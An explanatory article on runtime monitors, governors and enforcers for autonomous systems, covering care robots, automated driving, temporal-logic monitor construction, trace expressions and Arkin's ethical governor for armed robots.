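# Runtime monitors and governors for the decisions of autonomous systems

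## What monitors, governors and arbiters do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Engineers can add a second component that checks, while the system runs, whether an action it has just taken or is about to take breaks a stated expectation. A monitor only watches and reports, while a governor evaluates the system's options before it acts and can veto or replace them. Researchers have designed such components for armed robots, care robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, software agents that run on language models.

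*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates a care robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the dose. It now has three options, meaning actions or plans that it is considering and has not yet executed. It can immediately report the incident to a care worker elsewhere, which may help her health but overrides her choice. It can log the incident and reset its timer, which respects her choice but may leave her worse off. Or it can remind her again, though doing this repeatedly has the same result as logging the refusal and moving on. UConn Today, a university news site, described a physical robot that faces a similar problem, a toddler-sized Nao that uses a learned ethical principle to decide how often to remind people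 and when to notify a doctor.

### Where a check can sit

A chain of processing links the pill in the box to the robot's response, and an engineer could add a check at any of five points along it.

| Place | A check an engineer might write | What the check cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Do two separate sensors agree that the pill is still in the box? | What the robot will do about it |
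| Beliefs | Has the robot stored both "she took it" and "the pill is in the box"? | A false belief that contradicts nothing else |
| Options | Would reporting to the care worker break an instruction from the resident? | Options that the robot never generated |
| Chosen action | Is the robot about to send a report that the resident ruled out? | Better options that the robot discarded |
| Outcome | Did she take the dose within the hour? | Any way to undo the harm |

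An early check leaves more time to act than a late one, but it relies on weaker evidence, including predictions and facts that may be hard to get. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which works through a similar refusal, lists some of those facts: how severe the patient's condition is, her mental state, and physiological signs of her well-being. In that example, the robot supplies the values for severity and mental state. If it misjudges her mental state, the wrong option will still pass a flawless check, and the log will not show the error.

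### Reporting, vetoing and substituting

Designers choose how much power a check has separately from where they place it. The least powerful checks only report. The field that studies them is runtime verification, in which a monitor compares the events it observes in a running system with a formal specification, a statement of the expected behavior precise enough for a machine to check. The sequence of events observed so far is called the trace. After each new event, the monitor reports whether the trace satisfies the specification, violates it, or is not yet enough to decide.

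A rule in Ramanayake and Nallur's robot shows why the undecided verdict matters. If the resident acknowledged the reminder but did not take the medicine, the robot must report it to the care worker. While the robot has sent no report, the verdict is undecided, because the report might still come. If the rule sets a deadline of ten minutes, the monitor can detect a violation when the deadline passes without a report. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that a monitor can find a fault but cannot intervene.

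Runtime enforcement adds those means. An enforcer monitors the system and can also block, replace or add actions. The simplest intervention is the veto, which Ronald Arkin's governor for armed robots can use to stop a lethal action. The safety of a veto depends on what happens next. If a governor vetoed reporting, logging and reminding, the resident would have missed her dose and no care worker would learn of it.

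Substitution avoids that problem by supplying another action. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, an automated driving system, does this on the road. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the system computes separate safety constraints from individual sensor channels and switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the vehicle's state violates two or more of them. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot trigger the switch. Substitution takes extra design work, because the designer has to find an alternative that is safe from wherever the car is.

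A checker with more power can also do more harm when it is wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats a vehicle's checker as a classifier with two outputs, allow and intervene. The correct output is "intervene" exactly when continuing with the proposed action would violate a safety condition fixed in advance. The checker can therefore miss a real danger or raise a false alert. A false alert from a monitor that only reports wastes someone's attention, but one from an enforcer changes what the car does. Engineers must also test an enforcer by replaying simulated runs with it switched on, because its interventions can alter or remove the accident in the original run.

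A governor for the medication case must also deal with conflicts between health and autonomy. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) proposes dividing the work between two types of component. An evidential reasoner judges options on one concern, such as safety, privacy or the resident's autonomy. It turns information about each option into a logical or numerical form, for instance "reporting overrides her wishes". An arbiter combines the judgements of all the evidential reasoners into one decision, using a policy for conflicts that specifies, for example, how grave a risk to health must be before it outweighs a wish to be left alone.

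Dennis and Fisher also surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics, and found that most of them only veto or rank what the underlying system suggests. They thought this was not enough in cases that depend on a person's free will. In their example, a home-support robot whose owner smokes might first confirm that the owner knows the dangers and, if so, leave the matter alone from then on. Vetoing or ranking cannot produce this behaviour, because asking the owner was not among the suggested actions.

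### Why checks before deployment do not suffice

Autonomous systems need monitors, governors and arbiters because engineers cannot always establish beforehand that a system will never misbehave. For some programs they can, for example by model checking, which searches every possible run of a model or program for one that breaks the specification. But the search covers only the runs that the model contains. A home may have visitors, pets, badly labelled pill bottles and residents who say yes when they mean no, and nobody can list every combination in advance.

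The problem is worse when the decision-maker is learned, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Ramanayake and Nallur give the example of a neural network trained on the behaviour of care workers, which may act inconsistently even on cases from its own training data. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) states that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based methods, and that end-to-end machine learning does not make them trustworthy enough. It describes a trend away from correctness at design time and towards assurance at runtime.

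The trend does not make earlier testing redundant. According to the same work, simulation and testing remain the only realistic way to validate an autonomous system as a whole. A monitor checks only the run in progress, and it relies on design-time work to define what it should detect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that testing supplies known failure modes and calibrated thresholds, verification supplies proven properties and safety constraints, and the runtime layer uses both during operation. It concludes that no design-time method alone can guarantee that the system will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated.

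### Agents that store their reasons

How engineers build a decision-maker determines what a check can read. A BDI agent, for example, is a program that chooses plans using explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions, so a check can read the reasons for its choices. Beliefs are its information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. The terms come from psychology, but here they name entries in a data structure.

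*Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) gives an example of a plan for the goal of eating. The plan applies if the agent believes it has money but no food. The agent adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and then records the belief that it has eaten.

The agent works by repeating a cycle:

1. **Perceive.** The care robot's sensors register that the resident pressed "acknowledge" and that the pill has not moved.
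2. **Update beliefs.** The program stores "acknowledged" and "not taken", and deletes anything that these contradict.
3. **Select a plan.** It looks for plans that serve a current goal and whose conditions match its beliefs, and commits to one of them. That plan is now an intention.
4. **Act.** It carries out the next step, and the cycle starts again.

Because the cycle repeats, the programmer can have the agent drop an intention when the reason for it no longer holds. If the resident swallows the pill while the robot is preparing its report, the robot forms the new belief in time to cancel the report.

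In practice, a BDI agent rarely controls movement directly. Fisher describes a hybrid arrangement in which the agent makes the high-level choices and a conventional control system handles steering, balance and reflexes. He compares the agent to a pilot, who decides where to go and what to do in an emergency, and the control system to an autopilot, which can hold a course and altitude.

A learned policy, by contrast, is a function from observations to actions. Training sets its parameters, of which there may be millions. An engineer who inspects them finds only numbers, with no entry that reads "because she acknowledged the reminder and did not take the pill". A monitor can check the policy's inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards, but the monitor has no stored list of beliefs and intentions to consult. Language models complicate the contrast somewhat because they can write out a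 chain of thought before they answer, but that text is not a plan that an interpreter then executes line by line.

### Checking an action and checking a reason

Suppose the resident wants the robot to stay out of her bedroom unless she agrees. A check on actions searches the trace for an "entered bedroom" event with no consent before it. A check on reasons uses the agent's memory to test whether the robot ever intends to enter without believing that she consented.

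The action check and the reason check can disagree, so neither makes the other unnecessary. If the robot plans to enter a room without consent but finds the door locked, the action check passes because the robot did not enter. The reason check fails, which warns the engineers before somebody leaves the door open. If the robot instead mishears "no" as "go", it believes that it has consent, so the reason check passes. Only an action check with its own evidence of what the person said will catch the intrusion.

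Fisher argues that formal proof should focus on a robot's reasons for its decisions, because outcomes depend on slippery floors and other people in a way that decisions do not. Verifying the agent, he writes, means verifying what the system tries to do and why it decided to try. One of his sample specifications requires that, if a patient is in danger, the controller believes with at least 95 per cent probability that within two minutes a helper robot will want to assist. A camera could not confirm this, since it concerns one machine's belief about another machine's goal. Meeting the specification also does not guarantee that the patient gets help.

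Reasons matter most when a system is allowed to break rules. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) point out in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that a robot may have to ignore a legal or professional rule to save a life, and that people then need assurance that it breaks rules only for justifiable ethical reasons. A robot that enters the bedroom because it heard a fall and one that enters because the charger is there produce the same "entered" event. An action check could include an exception for falls, but if there was a fall and the battery was also low, the check would pass without establishing why the robot entered.

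A machine can check a BDI agent's reasons for choosing a plan. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a decision-making agent for unmanned aircraft. Researchers used model checking to verify that whenever the agent selected a plan that violated an ethical principle, it did so only because all the other available options were worse. This result concerns how the agent compared its options, which a trace of the aircraft's movements does not show.

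### The separation argument

The argument for a separate checker, whether it checks actions or reasons, is that it leaves engineers less to prove. If they prove that the checker, a much smaller part, is correct and give it final authority over the system's decisions, they can trust the whole system without proving that the complicated part is correct.

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version with an unverified complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module and switch that choose between them. The complex controller controls the system until the monitor detects an imminent violation of a safety constraint, and then the safety controller takes over.

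A checker can be easier to verify than the system it checks because safety goals are simpler than functional requirements, as SRI, a research institute, explained in a summary of its work for NASA. For example, keeping a braking distance takes only simple arithmetic, while driving someone comfortably across a city is an open-ended task. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) extends this idea to a system with one complex channel, presumed to contain faults, and a second channel so simple and thoroughly analysed that its makers could plausibly claim it was perfect.

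A checker can make a system much less likely to fail without anyone having to prove anything about the complex part. Let *p* be the probability that the complex part fails on a given occasion, and *q* the probability that the checker contains any fault. The combined system can fail only if the complex part fails and the checker is faulty. If these two events are independent, the probability of failure is at most *p* × *q*. If *p* is one in a thousand and *q* is one in a hundred, this upper limit is one in a hundred thousand.

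Dennis and Fisher similarly claim that, for governors, engineers can verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidential reasoners. Such a proof establishes that the decision follows the policy given the evidential reasoners' judgements, but the argument that those judgements are true relies on assumptions.

It assumes correct inputs. Dennis and Fisher observed that the case studies in their survey used very simple evidential reasoning or received facts in the right form from an outside source. If one dirty camera feeds both the controller and the checker, they fail together, so the multiplication above no longer holds and *q* gives no benefit. Separate sensors help, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that under the car industry's safety standard, makers cannot build each redundant channel to a lower grade unless it meets the original safety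 requirement by itself.

The specification also has to be right, which is hard. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that fitting a rule-book governor for autonomous vehicles to one locality takes nearly 200 rules, in several different orderings. Even two rules can conflict. Their care robot must not disobey the resident, and it must report a dose that she acknowledged but did not take. If she tells it not to report it, the robot cannot follow both rules, and a proof that the governor applies its rules faithfully does not resolve the conflict.

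Finally, the checker needs time. A car that is closing at 10 metres per second on a slower vehicle ahead, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, needs 10² / (2 × 6), or about 8.3 metres, to shed the difference in speed. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds another 5 metres. The car therefore needs about 13.3 metres in total, and a checker that raises the alarm at a gap of 10 metres is too late to prevent the collision. The monitor has to predict violations, and predicting them earlier produces more false alerts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a partial remedy, in which the system keeps computing a safe trajectory while the complex controller drives, so that it can revert to the latest one at any moment. A care robot usually has longer than half a second to respond when a resident refuses a pill, so its governor has time to ask her why.

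## Turning a rule into a monitor

Suppose a rule says that a robot must not move after a stop order until someone releases it. To check this, a monitor needs a version of the rule that settles what the English leaves open, such as whether one release cancels two stop orders and whether a release has to come at all. The version below is in linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs.

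A formula in this logic is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps. In the stop example, exactly one event occurs at each step: stop, release, move or wait. The name of an event is true at the steps where that event occurs, and operators add time:

- **X φ** ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- **G φ** ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
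- **φ U ψ** ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- **φ W ψ** ("weak until"): the same, except that ψ may never come, in which case φ has to hold for ever.

With ¬ for "not" and → for "if ... then", the stop rule becomes:

G(stop → (¬move W release))

The formula requires that after any stop order, no move occurs until a release. It uses W rather than U because U would also require a release to come eventually, so a robot that correctly stood still would break the rule if no release ever came. If two stop orders come before a release, that release cancels both, because each order only makes the robot wait for the next release.

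### Building the automaton

One way to turn a formula into a monitor is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each event into the condition the rest of the trace must satisfy. Let R stand for the stop rule. If the first event is a move, a wait or a release, the rest of the trace must still satisfy R. If the first event is a stop order, the rest must satisfy both R and "¬move W release". A wait or another stop order then changes nothing, a release removes the extra condition, and a move makes that condition false.

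Only three different formulas ever turn up, so the monitor needs only three states:

| State | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | After stop | After release | After wait | After move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | R | Stopped | Free | Free | Free |
| Stopped | R and (¬move W release) | Stopped | Free | Stopped | Violated |
| Violated | Nothing can satisfy it | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

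On the trace "move, stop, wait, move", the monitor starts in "free" and stays there after the first move. The stop order takes it to "stopped", the wait leaves it there, and the second move takes it to "violated". The verdict is undecided after each of the first three events and false after the fourth. It stays false even if a release arrives one step later. The monitor can treat the two moves differently without keeping a log, because its current state holds all the information about the past that the verdict depends on.

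*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) proves that progression is sound and complete up to finite traces, with all proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

### True, false and undecided

Temporal logic describes infinite traces, but a monitor observes only a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, addressed this mismatch by using three verdicts. The verdict on a finite trace is true if every infinite continuation satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

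They argue that two verdicts would mislead people, and illustrate this with a common bug in C++ programs. A program should not start a thread (a part that runs in parallel) before it has finished initialising, which gives the formula ¬spawn U init. The formula becomes permanently false if a thread starts first, and permanently true if initialisation finishes first. Before either event, a monitor with only two verdicts would have to raise a false alarm or report success too soon.

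The stop rule differs from this one because the monitor can never report it as true. However well the robot has behaved, its next two events could be a stop order followed by a move. If the log still shows "undecided" after ten years of operation, an engineer knows only that the robot has not broken the rule yet.

Progression by hand works for small formulas. Bauer and colleagues gave a procedure that builds a monitor for any formula in the logic:

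1. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces that satisfy the formula, and another that accepts exactly those that violate it.
2. For each state of both automata, work out whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace from there. Call the state live if it could.
3. Feed each event to both automata. If the first has no live state left, the verdict is false. If the second has none left, the verdict is true. Otherwise it is undecided.
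4. Combine the two into a single deterministic machine and shrink it to the smallest equivalent one.

A monitor built this way reports a violation at the earliest event that makes it inevitable, which can be before any rule has been broken. Suppose a second rule requires the robot's next event after a fire alarm to be a move, so that it clears the doorway. After a stop followed by an alarm, the robot has broken neither rule, but moving next would break the first and any other event would break the second. A monitor for both rules together reports "false" at the alarm, while two separate monitors would both report "undecided" until the next event.

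In the worst case, the number of states in a monitor grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. Engineers can avoid part of this growth by skipping the last step and tracking the set of states that the automata could be in. The worst case seems to be rare. When the three researchers built monitors for formulas from a catalogue of common specifications, the monitors that could reach a verdict had about as many states as their formulas had symbols. The method is still in use, and *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends it to a logic for systems whose parts run at the same time.

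### Rules that no finite trace can decide

For some sensible rules, a monitor of this kind can never reach a verdict. One example is "Every request is eventually answered", written G(request → F answer). Whatever has happened so far, the rest of the trace could contain one answer and no more requests, which satisfies the rule, or one more request that is never answered, which violates it. The monitor therefore has a single state and always reports "undecided". Even if a resident's request has gone unanswered for a month, the monitor can't report a violation, because the answer could still come.

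Adding a deadline fixes the rule. If the answer has to come within three steps of the request, the formula is G(request → (X answer ∨ XX answer ∨ XXX answer)), where ∨ means "or". The monitor now needs five states: nothing pending, a request pending for zero, one or two steps, and violated. On the trace request, wait, wait, wait, it reports "false" at the fourth event. A second request made while the first is pending needs no extra states, since the older deadline expires first and one answer satisfies both. The deadline is measured in steps, so if the monitor receives events only when something happens, three steps could take a second or a week. To set a deadline in minutes, engineers can add a clock tick as an event or use a timed version of the logic.

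The stop rule and the deadline rule are safety properties. Every trace that violates a safety property does so at some finite point, and nothing after that point can repair the violation. "Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, meaning that any finite trace can still be extended into one that satisfies it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) cites a theorem by Alpern and Schneider that every property combines a safety part and a liveness part.

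Monitors are useful for only some rules. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. Some liveness properties are monitorable. For example, a monitor for "the robot docks at some point" reports "true" as soon as the robot docks.

| Rule | Can the verdict become false? | Can it become true? |
|---|---|---|
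| No move between a stop order and a release | Yes | No |
| No thread starts before initialisation | Yes | Yes |
| The robot docks at some point | No | Yes |
| Every request gets an answer within three steps | Yes | No |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

They also corrected the common belief that monitoring suits only safety properties. One of their formulas requires that the robot either waits for ever, or waits and creeps until someone releases it. A robot that creeps for ever without a release violates this rule, but the violation doesn't become certain at any finite point, so the rule is not a safety property. It is still monitorable, because a release would make it true and a full-speed move before the release would make it false. With a safety property, an endless run of "undecided" verdicts would mean that the robot obeyed. With this rule, a robot that waits for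 ever and one that creeps for ever both produce that run, although only the first obeys.

Many rules that people write in practice can never get a verdict from a monitor. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which 44 per cent of formulas from the same catalogue of common specifications were not monitorable. The 2020 paper changes the semantics of the logic so that monitors can report something useful on more formulas. Adding a deadline is simpler, but somebody then has to choose how long it should be.

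### From monitor to governor

A monitor advances its automaton after each event, but a governor can also use the automaton to check the robot's options before it acts. For each option, the governor copies the current state, advances the copy as if the robot had taken that option, and removes the option if the copy reaches "violated". For example, if the automaton is in "stopped" and the robot can either move or wait, the governor removes "move" and leaves "wait". After the robot acts, the governor advances the real automaton using the event that occurred, which may differ from the chosen option if, say, the wheels jammed.

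For a plan with several actions, the governor runs the copy through all of them, but it has to guess what other people will do in the meantime. The plan "wait, then move" violates the stop rule unless a release arrives after the wait. The governor can remove the robot's own actions from the list, but it can only observe orders, releases and alarms.

Looking only one step ahead can also leave the robot with no permitted action. After a stop order and a fire alarm, the governor removes "move" because of the order and every other option because of the alarm. The robot could have avoided some conflicts like this by choosing differently several steps earlier, and designers of shields, which are enforcers placed around learned policies, compute those earlier choices in advance. That would not help here because the robot caused neither event, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

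### What halting can enforce

The crudest response to a forbidden step is to shut the system down just before it takes that step. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what this can achieve. His enforcers run an automaton alongside a program and check each step against the automaton before the program takes it. If the automaton has a transition for that step, the program continues. Otherwise, the enforcer terminates the program.

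He proved that such an enforcer can enforce only safety properties. His argument is based on the enforcer observing only one run, up to the present.

- It cannot compare runs, so each run must keep or break the rule by itself. "The robot's movements must not reveal whether the resident is at home" fails this condition, because it depends on how the robot would have moved if she had been out.
- It cannot see the future, so it has to reject a bad beginning even if later steps would have made up for it. The run might end right there.
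- It has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never act.

A rule that meets all of these conditions is a safety property, but an enforcer that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program does not stop the clock, so the deadline passes anyway. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, the enforcer can always prevent a violation, because a halted program takes no more steps.

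That second result is less useful than it looks, because a robot that shuts down two steps after a request has technically kept its three-step deadline but the resident still has no answer. Ligatti and colleagues count such cases differently. In their framework, if a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it, a run that ends after eight steps without a release breaks the rule, so halting at that point does not enforce it. The right convention depends on whether the harm comes from the system's actions or from its failure to act.

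A related weakness of safety properties is that forbidding more behaviour never violates them, so an enforcer for a stricter rule also enforces the original. Even a robot that never moves satisfies the stop rule.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied more powerful enforcers, which they describe as editors of a program's stream of actions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, as in Schneider's work. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, so a stopped robot that tries to move would stay still and keep talking to the resident. An insertion automaton can add actions, such as a warning beep before every move. An edit automaton can do all three.

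An enforcer is judged on soundness and transparency. It is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. An enforcer that never outputs anything is sound for many rules but not transparent.

An enforcer that can both suppress and insert actions can enforce more than safety properties. Suppose the robot must log every pill it takes from the cabinet by the end of each run. Halting the program cannot guarantee this, because the program might crash after taking a pill but before logging it. An edit automaton could hold back the "take" action until the program issues the "log" action, then carry out both. If the program crashes in between, the pill is still in the cabinet and the rule holds.

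This works only if the delay does no harm. Ligatti and colleagues distinguish effective enforcement, in which the output may differ from a valid run as long as it is equivalent, from precise enforcement, in which the enforcer must pass on each valid action before it considers the next. They note that interactive programs often need precise enforcement, because a program may wait for an action to return a result before it continues. Robots often have to wait in this way. If the program doesn't write the log entry until it detects the pill in its gripper, the enforcer waits for the entry while the program waits for the pill, and neither can continue. An enforcer may also be unable to insert the action that is needed, for example because it lacks a required password or cannot compute the action in time.

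### Trace expressions

Temporal logic states conditions that a trace has to meet. Trace expressions describe the permitted traces directly, in the way that a protocol does. Davide Ancona, Viviana Mascardi and others have developed them for about 15 years, largely at the University of Genoa. The current syntax appears in Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*. An expression can be the empty trace, or an event type followed by another expression, which they write with a colon. Four operators combine expressions: concatenation (one after the other), union (either), intersection (both at once) and shuffle (the two interleaved in any order). An expression can also refer to itself. The stop rule takes two lines:

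Free = (move : Free) ∨ (wait : Free) ∨ (release : Free) ∨ (stop : Stopped)

Stopped = (wait : Stopped) ∨ (stop : Stopped) ∨ (release : Free)

The monitor stores the current expression and replaces it after each event. The expression "Stopped" has no branch that begins with a move, so a move is a violation while "Stopped" is the current expression.

For this rule, the two notations do the same job. They come apart if the rule changes so that each stop order needs its own release, perhaps because two supervisors may have separate reasons to stop the robot. A finite automaton cannot check this, because it would have to count stop orders without any upper limit, and temporal logic has the same problem. A trace expression can keep the count in its own structure:

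Free = (move : Free) ∨ (wait : Free) ∨ (release : Free) ∨ (stop : (Owed · Free))

Owed = (release : ε) ∨ (wait : Owed) ∨ (stop : (Owed · Owed))

Here ε is the empty trace and the dot means "followed by". After three stop orders, the expression is Owed · Owed · Owed · Free. Each release removes one "Owed", and the robot may move only when all three are gone. Ancona and colleagues make the same point with a protocol that has to match every "push" onto a stack with a "pop". They also note that any temporal logic formula can be translated into a trace expression, but the reverse is not always possible. An engineer who can limit the number of stop orders does not need this extra power, because a finite automaton can count up to a fixed limit.

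More expressive languages often take more computing resources to run. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) reports that in experiments with trace expressions, checking time was linear in the length of the trace in most cases.

*RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) applies a language built on trace expressions to a group of software agents that help hospital staff allocate beds. In this language, an event is a set of fields with values, such as a sender and a receiver. An event type lists the fields that matter, and an event matches if it contains all of them with the right values. Fields can also hold variables, so an engineer could require that the release come from the same supervisor who gave the stop order. One of the paper's rules checks that a user does not change the subject before the agents have finished validating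 a proposed allocation. If the monitor finds a violation, the system adds it to the beliefs of a BDI agent, which can reason about it and warn the agents involved, but the monitor itself does not block anything.

### Missing and uncertain events

All of these constructions assume the monitor receives every event. Suppose it loses the second event of the earlier trace and receives move, gap, wait, move. The robot has broken the rule if the lost event was a stop order, but not if it was a wait. The monitor can track every state it might be in: "free" or "stopped" after the gap, the same two after the wait, and "free" or "violated" after the last move. If a new stop order then arrived, the robot would have to stand still, but the monitor still could not determine whether the robot had already disobeyed.

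A governor has to act despite this uncertainty. If it removes "move" whenever "stopped" is possible, the robot freezes after every lost message until someone sends a release. If it ignores the possibility, the robot will sometimes keep moving after a stop order. To choose between these policies, designers need to know how likely a lost message is to be a stop order.

Probabilistic trace expressions supply such numbers. Ancona and colleagues illustrate them with a fictional Mars rover that expects a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover is acting autonomously, the message is a routine ping with probability 0.9, or an order to go to maximum speed (0.05), stop (0.03) or go to low speed (0.02). If a message goes missing, the rover can infer that it was probably a ping, but that there is a 3 per cent chance it was an order to stop. If ten messages in a row go missing, over five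 hours, the probability that all of them were pings falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

In the original 2022 version of the formalism, designers wrote the probabilities into the expression itself. The 2026 version leaves the expression unchanged and gives each type of event its own probability, depending on which other types are possible at that point. Designers can therefore add probabilities to an existing specification. They can also take the probabilities from a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model of a process that one can observe only indirectly.

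Suppose the first message in a protocol is A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. After A comes C (0.6) or D (0.4), and after B comes E (0.3) or D (0.7). If the monitor misses both messages, it multiplies the probabilities along each path and gets 0.42 for A then C, 0.28 for A then D, 0.21 for B then D, and 0.09 for B then E. Now suppose it misses the first message but sees C as the second. The protocol allows C only after A, but Ancona and colleagues keep the probability of A at 0.7, because the first message might have been B and the C a violation. Treating A as certain would assume that the system obeys the protocol, which is what the monitor is supposed to check. But the model doesn't include how often agents break the protocol, so it cannot be used to calculate how far seeing C should raise the 0.7.

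The same method can handle observers who disagree. If three logs of one run differ on the second and fourth events, the monitor keeps the events that all three share and treats the second and fourth as gaps. This is cautious but discards evidence. In the researchers' example, two of the three logs match on each disputed event, and the merged trace does not record that.

The method has considerable practical limits. Each gap has to stand for exactly one missing event, so the monitor must know how many events it has lost. That is reasonable for a rover with a fixed timetable, but less so for a robot on a bad wireless link. Each gap can also multiply the number of possible states, which soon becomes too large for one monitor, so Ancona and colleagues suggest dividing the work among several. They have published a proof-of-concept implementation but leave analysis of its computing requirements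 and experiments in real settings to future work.

### Labels and facts

Even a monitor that receives every event receives it only as a label. Some software has to decide whether what just happened counts as a "move", and the automaton doesn't check that decision. Schneider raised this problem using the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule has two states and is easy to verify, but it captures the rule only if the label "send" covers every way the program can send a message, some of which may be deep in the system. He also required that the program be unable to tamper with the automaton or its inputs. Costantini cites a judgement that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in deploying runtime verification. Choosing the labels is a large part of that work.

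The labels in the stop rule are no easier to define and detect. "Stop" may come from a button, a spoken word or a raised hand, and a speech recogniser that misses the word produces no event. A supervisor who says "OK" to somebody else may trigger "release" by mistake. "Move" could mean a command to the motors, a rotation of the wheels or a change of position, and it is unclear whether swinging an arm while the wheels stay still counts.

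The right source for a label also depends on what the checker does with it. A governor has to use motor commands, because it must check a move before it happens. A monitor that uses the same commands will miss a robot rolling down a ramp with its motors off, because the monitor receives only "wait" events and keeps reporting no violation. A monitor that reads the wheel sensors would catch the roll, but only after it had started.

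## Arkin's governor for armed robots

The most important label for an armed robot is "combatant". In the late 2000s, with US Army funding, Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a governor that decides whether a robot may fire once its sensors have supplied that label. According to Dennis and Fisher, the field generally credits the group with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine.

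The governor is named after James Watt's device for keeping steam engines running within safe bounds. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) describe it as a bolt-on component between the robot's controller and its actuators. When the controller proposes lethal force, the governor can allow the action, block it or substitute an acceptable alternative. If it intervenes, it notifies the robot's planner and the human operator which constraint the action would have broken.

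### From sensor data to permission

The governor has two stages. The first, evidential reasoning, turns sensor data, mission information and outside intelligence into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The second, constraint application, tests those statements against a stored list of prohibitions and obligations. Each entry on the list records its legal origin, whether it is active on this mission, a description for human readers and a logical formula. The formula that protects cultural property is:

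TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the strike is forbidden.

Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, and the design requires a special two-key permission to change them. The rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when its forces may or must use force on a given mission, sit in short-term memory. For each proposed strike, the governor goes through these checks:

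1. **Preconditions.** Someone has authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility.
2. **Identification.** The robot's certainty about the target is above a threshold set before the mission. If it is not, the robot can manoeuvre to get better evidence instead of firing.
3. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must come out false.
4. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must come out true, so a lawful strike that no order requires does not go ahead.
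5. **Proportionality.** The governor must find a weapon and a release position whose expected harm is acceptable given the importance of the target.

If an identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot holds fire and asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

Missing evidence affects the third and fourth checks in opposite ways. The robot does not fire if the fact that would trigger an obligation is missing. But if the software treats absent statements as false, a prohibition does not block firing when the fact that would trigger it is missing, so a cemetery that is not on the map would get no protection.

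For the proportionality check, the prototype rated each target's military necessity from 1 to 5 and looked up how much collateral damage that rating allowed: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. It then searched for a weapon and release position, starting with the weapon most effective against the target. It discarded release positions that broke a prohibition and kept the remaining one with the least expected harm. If that harm exceeded the limit, the prototype tried a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passed, the governor withheld permission.

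This procedure minimises harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that passes. It can therefore accept a large bomb that is within the limit without examining a smaller missile that would kill no civilians.

### A funeral and a convoy

The group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for autonomous robots. A simulated drone flew a set route with orders to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two kill zones. The researchers had its controller propose lethal force against every enemy it identified.

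In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone. The evidence stage produces four relevant statements: the target is identified, is a gathering of soldiers, is in the kill zone, and is near a cultural landmark, because the cemetery counts as one. The last statement makes the cultural property formula true, so the governor blocks the strike at the third check, before assessing proportionality, and reports the reason to the commander.

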